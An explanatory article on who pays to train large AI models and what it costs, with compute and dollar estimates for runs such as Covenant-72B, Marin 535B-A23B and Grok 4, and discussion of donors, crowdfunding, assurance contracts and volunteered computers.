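# How individuals and collectives finance the training of large AI models

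## What does it cost to train a large AI model?

A large generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images or code, and building one has usually taken a company's money and data centre. Since 2022, others have also financed some of these models: wealthy individuals, foundations, small donors, volunteers who lend their computers, and networks that pay contributors in cryptocurrency. What they can build depends first on cost. Renting the computers for the final training run costs roughly $1 million for a mid-sized language model and hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models. The companies that build the largest models spend far more on the rest of the development work.

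### What training does

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and uses its parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them a little at a time until the probabilities fit real text well. Anyone who has the trained parameters can run or alter the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download.

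A token of text is unrelated to a crypto token, which is a tradable digital coin on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses enormous quantities of ordinary text and produces a model that can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, and many add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

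A single chip would take years or centuries to do all this computation, so developers split the work among thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). In the standard method, groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and process their own batch of text. Each group calculates how every parameter should change, and the groups must combine these changes before any of them can start the next batch. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), modern AI relies on expensive, tightly linked hardware because the GPUs must communicate after every batch.

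Participants in a crypto network trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, over ordinary internet links. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of changes to the model comes to about 145 gigabytes. A typical home connection uploads at around 60 megabits per second, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI. At that speed, one upload takes more than five hours. The run had over 110,000 steps, so sending every change after each step would have taken nearly seventy years. Inside a data centre, the same exchange takes seconds or less. Covenant-72B's developers could train without a data centre only by compressing the changes heavily and sending them rarely.

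### From parameters to dollars

The unit of account is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much work a training run takes; FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. For language models a simple rule gives the total to a good approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The program performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

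For mixture-of-experts models, the rule should count only the active parameters, because each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give an estimate about eighteen times too high.

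Covenant-72B uses all 72.7 billion of its parameters for every token, and it was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Converting that into dollars requires the chip's speed, a guess at how much of that speed a real run achieves, and a rental price. Nvidia's B200, the chip that Covenant-72B's participants used, has a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate uses 40% of the peak. At that rate, the job takes about 148,000 GPU-hours, or 18,500 hours on a machine with eight B200s. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report on a rival project, gives a rental price of about $50 an hour for such a machine in mid-2026, which brings the total to about $930,000.

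The 40% figure matters a good deal. It is reasonable for chips in one place. Cruz's team averaged 31% with chips spread across five American data centres and estimated that this was about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, which implies 47% for a single site. Covenant-72B's chips ran more slowly. Each peer (one participant's machine or group of machines) computed for a fixed 20 minutes, taking 30 steps and processing 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, and then spent about 70 seconds communicating. If each peer was a single eight-chip machine, training on 1.1 trillion tokens at that pace took about 33,000 machine-hours, and the chips ran at a little under a quarter of their peak speed while computing.

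Estimated costs are similar for older chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate training costs on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. It assumes the chips run at 15 to 35% of peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

| Assumptions for a run of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
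|---|---|---|
| B200 at 40% of peak, $6.25 per GPU-hour | 148,000 | $0.9 million |
| B200 at the pace reported by Lidin and colleagues, $6.25 per GPU-hour | 263,000 | $1.6 million |
| H800 at 35% of peak, $1.50 per GPU-hour | 385,000 | $0.6 million |
| H800 at 15% of peak, $3.00 per GPU-hour | 899,000 | $2.7 million |

"Roughly $1 million" is therefore right to within a factor of two or three. It is a rental price, and owners of hardware pay less. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs based on cloud rental were about twice as high on average as costs based on the wear and power of chips that developers own. The figure also doesn't measure what the crypto network paid its participants, who received crypto tokens instead of dollars. An average of 24.4 peers were submitting work at any time, but only 16.9 had it accepted, so the machine time that people gave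 up was probably worth closer to $2.4 million.

### What the $1 million leaves out

Before the final training run, developers pay for small-scale trials, failed runs, and models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total research spending on compute at three companies, and found that final runs made up about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai, and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. If the same proportions held for a model the size of Covenant-72B, a $1 million final run would come with another $3 million to $9 million of spending on computing.

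A newcomer may need less, because others have published what works. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found only weak evidence of it, since MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's share does not.

Cruz's project was similarly lopsided, on a small budget. By the rule of six, its tests used about 200 times as much compute as its headline run. In the months before that run, the team put almost 15 trillion tokens through test models of 1.5 billion parameters. The headline run put 1.1 billion tokens through a 100-billion-parameter model over two days, before the team stopped it to save money.

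Salaries are the other large omission. Epoch AI, summarising the 2024 study of rising costs, put research staff at 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date), hardware at 47 to 67%, and energy at 2 to 6%. Data can also be expensive when a developer licenses text or pays people to write it. Covenant-72B's developers avoided most of that expense by pretraining on DCLM, a public collection of web text that other researchers had cleaned.

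Post-training added little to their costs. They fine-tuned on 14.8 billion tokens, which took just over 1% as much compute as pretraining. This stage costs more for models that learn to reason through long reinforcement learning. Each FLOP also costs more, because the chips spend most of their time generating attempted answers, which uses them inefficiently.

### What a frontier model costs

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of Covenant-72B. Epoch AI also estimated the cost in two ways, both of which gave a median of $490 million. One method spread the price of the chips over their useful life, then added the run's share of that price to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

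According to Epoch AI's trend figures from November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The 2024 study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. No run had visibly passed that mark by July 2026, when the highest cost in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, was still in the hundreds of millions.

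Companies mostly keep their training compute secret, though, and a disclosure in December 2026 suggests that outsiders have overestimated it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The total includes post-training, according to a secondhand report on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). At the B200 rental rate worked out above, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million, and Anthropic presumably pays less than that rate. The company's largest models may well have taken more compute. Still, the final training run for a frontier model in late 2026 can evidently cost well under $200 million, whereas the Grok 4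 estimate alone would suggest half a billion or more.

An organisation that can carry out such a run has costs beyond the run itself. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. This covers experiments and serving customers as well as training. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

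### Four ways to pay, and where the machines stand

Someone without a company's budget can cover a training bill in four ways.

- **One rich donor** pays for the computing, or gives it to an organisation that trains models. A million dollars is within reach of many people and foundations; half a billion is within reach of very few.
- **Many small donors** raise the same money in pieces. Ten thousand people who give $100 each could rent the machines for one run of Covenant-72B's size, provided that it works the first time.
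- **Volunteered machines** replace money with processing time. Owners lend their computers and bear the electricity bill themselves.
- **Crypto-token rewards** pay the owners of machines for their work. The network creates new crypto tokens, its emissions, and hands them out to participants, who recover their costs in dollars only if somebody wants to buy those crypto tokens.

Start-ups that train models on pooled computers also raise ordinary investment, so a crowd may supply the machine time while investors pay the engineers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, counted about $145 million of venture capital in the most prominent of these start-ups.

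Donated money can rent an ordinary data centre, but machines that people lend or contribute for a reward are in many places and belong to many people. Writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms, but Kryś and colleagues distinguish them. Distributed training takes place across several distant sites under one coordinating owner, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. Developers usually do this because the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and a single site may not be able to supply enough electricity. Decentralised training uses computers that belong to many independent owners. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect.

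Kryś and colleagues also require decentralised training to have no central coordinator, but they concede that no project has fully achieved this, so ownership of the machines is the more usable test. Cruz's run therefore counts as distributed, because one team rented all 48 GPUs, even though they communicated over the open internet. Some decentralised runs, such as INTELLECT-1, are whitelisted, meaning that only approved participants can join. Others, such as Covenant-72B, are permissionless and open to anyone who meets the technical requirements.

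Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres that developers use to build and run it. One of its main tools is the compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a law imposes duties on the developer or presumes the model is risky.

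## Which large models have wealthy individuals and foundations paid for?

Most wealthy donors behind AI models have given computing time, and few have given money for a particular model. In the largest run described here, a small non-profit team trained Marin 535B-A23B in 2026 on chips that the family foundation of Nvidia's co-founder paid for. The computing time was worth roughly $9 million at rental prices, which is about ten times the price of a run like Covenant-72B's and a fiftieth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

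### EleutherAI and Stable Diffusion

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model whose parameters OpenAI had kept private, but lacked the computers to train it. Google gave them free time on its AI chips, called TPUs, through the TPU Research Cloud, a programme for researchers. They used these chips to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters released in June 2021, on about 400 billion tokens. By the rule of six, the training took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

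To train a bigger model, the group needed Nvidia chips, which CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that was becoming a GPU cloud company, supplied. EleutherAI released the model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. It has 20 billion parameters and took about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP to train. The licence for both models let anyone run, alter or sell them. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023, with backing from companies such as Stability AI and Hugging Face and from the investor Nat Friedman.

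Stability AI, the company of former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, paid to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Researchers at LMU Munich and the start-up Runway had developed the method. Mostaque said publicly in August 2022 that the training used 256 Nvidia A100 chips for a total of 150,000 GPU-hours, at a market price of $600,000. This is equivalent to $4 per GPU-hour and a little over three weeks of continuous training. GPT-NeoX-20B would have cost about $500,000 to train at the same rate if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

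It is harder to establish how much of the $600,000 was Mostaque's own money. He said that he had financed Stability's early work himself, and the $101 million that the company raised from investors came in October 2022, two months after the model's release. But Stability paid the bill, and Mostaque's figure does not separate his savings from any other early funds. The sum is best read as an upper limit on his personal contribution to the final training run, which is all it covers.

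Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and use it commercially, except for a list of banned uses. It spread quickly, and by October Stability and Runway were in dispute over the release of version 1.5. Stability then spent heavily on computing. Mostaque resigned as its chief executive in March 2024, amid reports that the company was struggling to pay its bills.

### OLMo and a billionaire's institute

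Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014 and financed it until his death in 2018, after which his estate continued to do so. The institute's OLMo language models, which began to appear in 2024, come with their training data and code as well as their weights. The institute trained the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, released in March 2025, on about 6 trillion tokens, which implies a little over 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out three years earlier.

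By then, Allen's money was no longer the institute's only funding. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute and its partners $152 million to build open models for science, about half of it from Nvidia. There were reports in June 2026 that the OLMo series was ending. If they are right, the series lasted less than three years despite funding from Allen, the federal government and Nvidia.

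### Marin and the Huang Foundation

David Hall and Percy Liang created Marin at Stanford University in 2024, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). They call it an open lab. Researchers post the aim and hypothesis of each experiment before they run it, and outsiders can review the code and follow the measurements live. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that failures stay on the record too. BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, had already published live training logs for its model BLOOM in 2022, but Marin applies this openness to every experiment from the start.

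Like EleutherAI, Marin started on Google's chips, and it credits the TPU Research Cloud programme with making the project possible. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the programme first gave the team 512 processor cores, which the team used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. That model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

The next model, Marin 32B, began training on spare chips that Google could take back at any moment. One full-time employee looked after the run. The loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) kept jumping, and the team had to change the model partway through and move to a more stable set of machines. Marin 32B still outperformed OLMo 2 32B, the previous best model with fully public data and code, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

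Marin then joined Open Athena, a non-profit founded in 2024 to bring frontier AI to universities. Its four founders include David Siegel, co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma, and Jeff Hammerbacher, Open Athena's chief executive. Open Athena now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, a team that has grown from one to ten. It has not published what they cost. At an assumed $400,000 each in annual pay and overheads, they would cost $4 million a year, a little under half the value of the machine time for the largest run, which was roughly $9 million.

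The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, provided the computing for the 535-billion-parameter run. Open Athena announced the gift on 2 September 2026 and did not mention a dollar value or any conditions on the model. Marin publishes the weights, intermediate versions, data recipe and code of its models.

#### What the gift was worth

Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, supplies the figures for an estimate. The team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on 15 July. It allowed about 25 days to prepare them and about 80 days to train:

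**768 chips × 24 hours × 80 days ≈ 1.47 million GPU-hours**

At $6.25 per GPU-hour, the mid-2026 rental price of the similar B200, this comes to $9.2 million. The gift also included the preparation time, and pretraining finished on 5 November, 113 days after the chips arrived. However, a customer who rents hundreds of chips for months usually pays less than the advertised rate, so the table also uses an assumed bulk price of $3.00.

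| Period | GPU-hours | At $3.00 an hour | At $6.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training time, 80 days | 1.47 million | $4.4 million | $9.2 million |
| 15 July to 5 November, 113 days | 2.08 million | $6.2 million | $13.0 million |
| The same chips for a year | 6.73 million | $20.2 million | $42.0 million |

The last row matters because Hall describes the grant as support for Marin's computing over the coming year. If the grant provides the same number of chips all year, it could be worth several times as much as this one run.

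Huxiu reports 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each a rack of 72 linked chips. That makes 792 chips, 24 more than Dial counts, and the extra ones may have been spares. Huxiu also gives the planned training compute as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of six gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ for 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A small gap is expected, because the plan was for slightly more tokens and the rule leaves out some operations. The run used over five times the compute of Covenant-72B, about four-fifths that of DeepSeek-V3, and around half a percent of the estimate for Grok 4.

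The model funded by the Huang gift was a smaller step for Marin than its parameter count suggests. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's Snowball model used a tenth of the compute of Marin 32B, and Dial puts Snowball at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Marin 32B must therefore have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on borrowed Google chips and with one full-time employee. The Huang gift little more than doubled that compute. Much of the improvement the team hopes for comes from a better recipe. Hall reports that Marin's mixture-of-experts design trained 3.6 times as fast in practice as its older design, which uses every parameter for every token.

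#### A deadline in the design

Dial writes that the team's goal of having the best possible model by December shaped the design. Every week the engineers asked whether spending another week making the chips run faster would give a better model than launching immediately. They also stayed close to designs that had already trained smoothly, because a failed run would have wasted most of the gift.

The training ran slowly. If 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP took 1.47 million GPU-hours, each B200 averaged about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, less than a quarter of its peak. At 40% of peak, the same training would have cost about $5 million instead of $9 million.

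Part of the reason is how a mixture-of-experts model works. In most layers of this model, a block of 384 small networks, called experts, does much of the processing. A router sends each token to 8 of them, and 2 further experts process every token. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to the right chip and back at each of these layers. When the router sends too many tokens to the same expert, the software drops the excess, and that expert doesn't process them.

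Huxiu reports that in earlier Marin tests, the share of dropped tokens rose from about 7% to about 40% when the team lengthened the training passages from 4,000 tokens to 65,000. With longer passages, a batch of fixed size holds fewer separate texts, which makes the load less even. The engineers therefore began the big run with short passages and lengthened them later. A new routing scheme cut the dropped share to about 3% for the short passages.

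#### The forecast

Before the launch, the team published a forecast of the finished model's loss on the texts in Paloma, a standard benchmark. A loss of *L* means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of *e*⁻ᴸ, so lower is better.

The method is to train several small models, plot their loss against their compute, and extend the curve. Such curves usually have this form:

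**L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)**

*C* is the training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *A* and *α* are determined from the small models. Marin trained four of these, with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion total parameters, using about 1% of the compute of the main run. Training them also revealed a fault that could have ruined the main run. The adjustments to the parameters grew steadily larger during training, so the engineers added a correction to stop this.

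The approach had worked before, on a 129-billion-parameter model in spring 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 and did slightly better. Hall puts the result within 1% of the forecast. A loss of 2.252 corresponds to a probability of 10.5% for the correct token, and a 1% lower loss would raise that to 10.8%.

The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model extrapolates further, from runs 300 times smaller. The forecast was for 1 December, and pretraining ended almost four weeks earlier. Hall wrote in early September, two or three weeks into the run, that it was in line with predictions. That is encouraging, but it covers only the beginning of the run.

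Even the final loss is not a clean test of the formula. Dial's chart of the run marks changes to the training data mix and to the software that moves tokens between chips. Open Athena had said in advance that it would keep improving the model during training, so the forecast was a minimum for the model's performance. If the model beats the forecast, those improvements may explain why. A result much worse than the forecast would be more informative, because it would show a problem at large scale that the small models could not reveal.

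Forecasting a model's loss helps a project that depends on gifts, because donors can see what a larger grant is likely to buy and engineers can notice a failing run before it uses up the available chip time. But a low loss does not guarantee a useful assistant, since skill at coding, mathematics or operating other software also depends on post-training.

#### What Snowball suggests

Snowball is the first Marin model to receive serious post-training, so it is the best hint of how the larger Marin model may turn out. It has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and the team trained it on 10 trillion tokens using Google's chips. Feuer judges that the version released on 29 October 2026 is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weights models of similar size.

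That estimate comes from Marin's own evaluation, in which Snowball ranked about level with GPT-OSS, the open-weights models OpenAI released in August 2025. Across all the tests, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 and GPT-OSS 8.93, where lower is better. Only a difference above 4.14 would be statistically significant, so the tests don't show which is better. The comparison also leaves out larger open models, and the gap to the best of those is probably wider.

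Feuer blames part of the difficulty on how little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is publicly available. Other start-ups buy theirs from brokers, and donated chips do not solve the shortage. Marin also had help from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena, who made substantial contributions to one of its models for the first time.

### Dependence on one donor

Marin gets its engineers from one non-profit and the computing for its largest run from one foundation. The gift is tiny relative to the foundation's assets. *Lori Huang's Nvidia-funded foundation gained about $2.3 billion in a day* (Borrelli, 2026) reports that the foundation had $9.2 billion at the end of 2024, and $9.2 million is a tenth of one percent of that. The Huangs could easily pay for ten more such runs, but they could just as easily lose interest, and Marin has no comparable source to turn to.

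The events of November 2026 showed how exposed such a project is. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, and two days later Pho (2026) published *What will become of Jensen and Lori Huang’s San Francisco philanthropy?* The board brought Huang back on 23 November. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day, adding about $2.3 billion to the value of the foundation's 59 million shares.

None of this interrupted the training, which had finished a week before the resignation. If this had happened in August, the team would already have had the chips, and the run would probably have continued. Everything Marin has published will remain available whatever its donors do, but the next run is at risk because it will need more funding.

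Marin has at least shown that it can change donors. To use the Huang gift, the engineers moved all their software from Google's chips to Nvidia's, which Hall lists among the main jobs before the launch. One person could hardly have done this, so the salaries from Open Athena protect the project if it loses a computing donor, as long as Open Athena can keep paying them.

### What the donors gain

Mostaque gained the most obvious return. Stability AI owed its reputation more to Stable Diffusion, which cost $600,000 to train, than to anything else, and investors valued the company at about $1 billion two months after the model came out. CoreWeave, then a little-known cloud company, gained a well-known user through its loan to EleutherAI. Google gets researchers who learn to use its chips and publish software that runs on them.

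The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, buys computing time from CoreWeave and donates it to universities and non-profit institutes. By May 2026 these donations had reached $108.3 million, according to The Manila Times' *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave* (2026). CoreWeave buys its chips from Nvidia. Nvidia had also invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and agreed to buy some of its unsold capacity for $6.3 billion, according to Analytics Insight's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang’s Foundation Donates $108M in CoreWeave AI Compute*. Some investors worry about such "circular financing", in which a supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

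The charity's purchases are less than 2% of the capacity agreement, too small to matter much there. The foundation must also give money away anyway, because US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, or about $460 million for a foundation with $9.2 billion.

Nvidia probably gains more from Marin's software. Marin's engineers write their programs in JAX, a Google system that most people associate with Google's chips. According to Huxiu, they found no fast enough way to spread a model's experts across Nvidia chips in JAX, so they wrote their own. That code is public, and it makes Nvidia's chips more attractive to other teams that use JAX.

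A second recipient, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, has a closer tie to Nvidia. The foundation gave it computing time, which UW Medicine announced on 8 October in *Institute for Protein Design receives AI computing power* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the institute released its first model developed jointly with Nvidia, according to Stiffler's *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* (2026). The institute's director, David Baker, called the grant "transformational". Nvidia has also said it will offer free engineering help to some of the foundation's recipients, so a gift from the Huangs can lead directly to a working relationship with the company.

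Siegel has no such visible commercial interest in Marin. He has said that "the frontier of AI shouldn't be built inside a black box", and Open Athena's stated purpose is to give universities models that they can take apart. Huang gives a similar reason for the foundation's gift. Both may be sincere, but Nvidia still sells more chips if universities learn to train large models on them.

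## Can small gifts of money or computer time pay for a large model?

Small donors could free a project like Marin from depending on one foundation, but so far they have worked on a much smaller scale. The most they pledged in the campaigns described here was about $56,000, for an image model. Contributors of data-centre chips have done more, training a language model that would cost about $120,000 at rental prices.

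### The economics of a free model

An open-weights model is what economists call a public good, because people who paid nothing can use it as freely as people who paid. Suppose that a training run costs $1 million and that 20,000 people would each get $100 of value from the model. The run is worth doing, because it creates $2 million of value, and if everyone gave $50 they would all come out $50 ahead. But one $50 gift rents an eight-chip machine for about an hour, out of the about 20,000 hours the run needs. Each person does better to keep the money, since the model will be trained anyway if the others pay, and the gift is wasted if they don't.

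The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons people don't contribute to a public good. Free riders expect others to pay and want the benefit for nothing. People who lack assurance would happily pay their share but fear that too few others will. In his example, a town needs a six-foot dike to hold back a river. Even if nobody would knowingly free ride, people may stay home because they don't want to work on a dike that ends up too low.

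Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter deal with the second problem by collecting money only if pledges reach a target, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. Donors to the $1 million run would then not risk losing $50 on a project that raises only half of what it needs, but they could still lose it if the run is funded and then fails.

Free riding remains, since anyone who expects the campaign to reach its target can save $50 by not pledging. The organiser could prevent this by requiring a pledge from all 20,000 people. Every pledge would then be necessary, so holding back would save $50 but lose a model worth $100. Everyone pledging would be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. But nobody pledging would also be an equilibrium, because a lone pledge takes a few minutes to make and achieves nothing. If people expect the campaign to fail,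 they won't pledge, and it will fail as a result.

### Paying donors when a campaign fails

Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, adds a bonus to the refund. If the campaign misses its target, the organiser returns the pledges and pays each person who pledged a little extra. Tabarrok works through a case with ten people and a $5 bonus in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). With the same bonus in the example above, each person's gain would be:

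| Choice | If anyone else declines | If everyone else pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $0 | $0 |
| Pledge, with an ordinary refund | $0 | $50 |
| Pledge, with a $5 bonus | $5 | $50 |

With the bonus, each person does better by pledging, whatever the others do. In theory, everyone therefore pledges and the organiser never pays a bonus. But if even one person refused, the organiser would owe almost $100,000 to the other 19,999, so somebody has to put that money at risk first.

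The argument also assumes that everyone values the model at more than the price. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, examines what happens when some people may not want it at all. Suppose that the 20,000 valuations range evenly from $0 to $200, and that people know only their own. The contract that raises most then needs 10,000 signatures, and people sign if they value the model at more than $100. Apart from the bonus, self-interested people have a reason to sign only if their own signature might tip the balance. After bonuses, the organiser can therefore expect to raise:

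**$100 × 10,000 × the probability that exactly 10,000 people sign**

The probability is about 0.56%, so the expected sum is about $5,600 for a model worth $2 million to its users. Four times as many people would only double the sum, because it grows with the square root of their number. Tabarrok mistakenly writes that it grows in direct proportion to their number, but the profit formula in his own paper gives the square root.

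The contract could raise much more if the organiser could be sure that everyone valued the model at some minimum amount. If all 20,000 people valued it at $60 or more, the contract could charge each just under $60 and raise almost $1.2 million. But the organiser of a free download would probably struggle to find 20,000 such people. A commenter on the post, who has co-written a paper on these contracts, expects little revenue from groups much larger than 100 and thinks projects would still need a benefactor.

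People are more generous than this theory predicts. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to fund a project. Each student knew only what the project was worth to them. On average, its total value to the group was twice its cost, as in the example above. With ordinary refunds, the groups funded 43.5% of projects. A 20% bonus raised this to 60.5%, and a bonus only for pledges in the first minute raised it to 67.0%. The difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the organiser less. Without bonuses, groups that started slowly rarely caught up.

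Ten students watching each other's pledges arrive are in a very different position from 20,000 strangers, who must also judge whether the organiser can train a model at all. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) argue in *Signaling Quality* that a bonus can help here, because organisers who expect to miss their target have more to lose by offering one. In a laboratory test, investors put more money into projects whose organisers had chosen to offer a bonus, according to Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024). But some organisers of poor projects offer bonuses too. Donors also get a bonus only if the fundraising fails, so it does not compensate them if the training goes wrong later.

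### Unstable Diffusion and Chroma

Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community that generated adult images, tried to raise $25,000 on Kickstarter in December 2022, according to *Kickstarter Boots AI-Generated Art Projects*. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* reports that the group said the money would be used to train a new model on 75 million images, with about a third each of anime and cosplay, images from art websites, and photographs. At the $4 per GPU-hour that Mostaque's figures imply, $25,000 would have bought about 4% of the computing used to train Stable Diffusion. The group could realistically have afforded only to train an existing model further.

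The campaign raised $56,177 from 867 backers, according to CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI-Generated Art*. That is about $65 each, and free riding did not keep the total from passing twice the target. The campaign failed because Kickstarter suspended it on 21 December, after protests from artists. The company also published *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, in which it placed itself "on the side of creative work and the humans behind that work". One of its concerns was AI software trained on artists' images without their consent.

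Backers lost no money, and darjr's *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project* reproduces a notice to one of them that cancels a $30 pledge without charging it. Unstable Diffusion received nothing from the campaign and asked supporters to give through its own website instead, as Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]* reports. PromptLayer's *Unstable Diffusion* puts those gifts at about $26,000 by mid-2023, less than half of what the Kickstarter backers had pledged, but it is a software vendor's blog post, so the figure is not very reliable.

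A refund threshold needs a trusted intermediary to handle the pledges, and that intermediary can veto a project. Kickstarter has had formal rules for projects that use or build AI since August 2023 (*Introducing Our AI Policy*, 2023). The payment processor has a veto too. Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter Attacks Adult Comics While Updating its Rules* (2026) reports that Kickstarter banned adult content in May 2026, apparently because of its payment processor, Stripe. Kickstarter soon withdrew the new rules, but warned in *An Apology* that Stripe could still suspend a campaign Kickstarter had approved, even while it was running. Unstable Diffusion would have faced the same risk outside Kickstarter, because its direct donations also went through Stripe, according to PromptLayer.

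Chroma, an image model released in 2025, avoided most of this because one person paid. While the model was still training, its developer, known as lodestones, asked for small gifts through the tipping site Ko-fi. But in *Chroma1-Base*, lodestones thanks an anonymous donor who "funded the pretraining run and data collections" and a company, Fictional.ai, that offers Chroma on its platform. The model's page does not give the size of either contribution. Chroma has more in common with models financed by wealthy donors than with crowdfunded ones. Ko-fi or a payment company could have cut off the small gifts without stopping the main run.

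The donor only had to pay for adapting an existing model, because Chroma started from FLUX.1-schnell, an image model with open weights and 12 billion parameters. The developer replaced an oversized component of 3.3 billion parameters with a 250-million-parameter version, which reduced the total to 8.9 billion, and trained the result on 5 million images.

### Lending computers

The most successful run on donated machines relied on substantial gifts from a few donors. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* credits 30 contributors with the computing for its 10-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on 1 trillion tokens with up to 14 machines at a time. By the rule of six, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of the compute of Covenant-72B. At the B200 rental rate used earlier, it would cost about $120,000, or $4,000 per contributor. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*,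 people without data-centre chips could contribute by paying about $20 an hour to rent them through Prime Intellect.

CrowdGPT, a project that appeared in 2026, asks the public to contribute their own computers. Participants install a program that downloads a shared model, which their machines are meant to train together. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes the first model, which has 657,787,392 parameters. The page also gives a figure of 502 million, but the layer sizes it lists add up to the larger number. The developer generated the starting weights from a fixed random seed and published a checksum, so participants can confirm that they all have the same copy.

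Those published weights are random numbers, so Crowd-v1 could not write a coherent sentence when it came out. Testing it against small models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B is pointless until participants have trained it.

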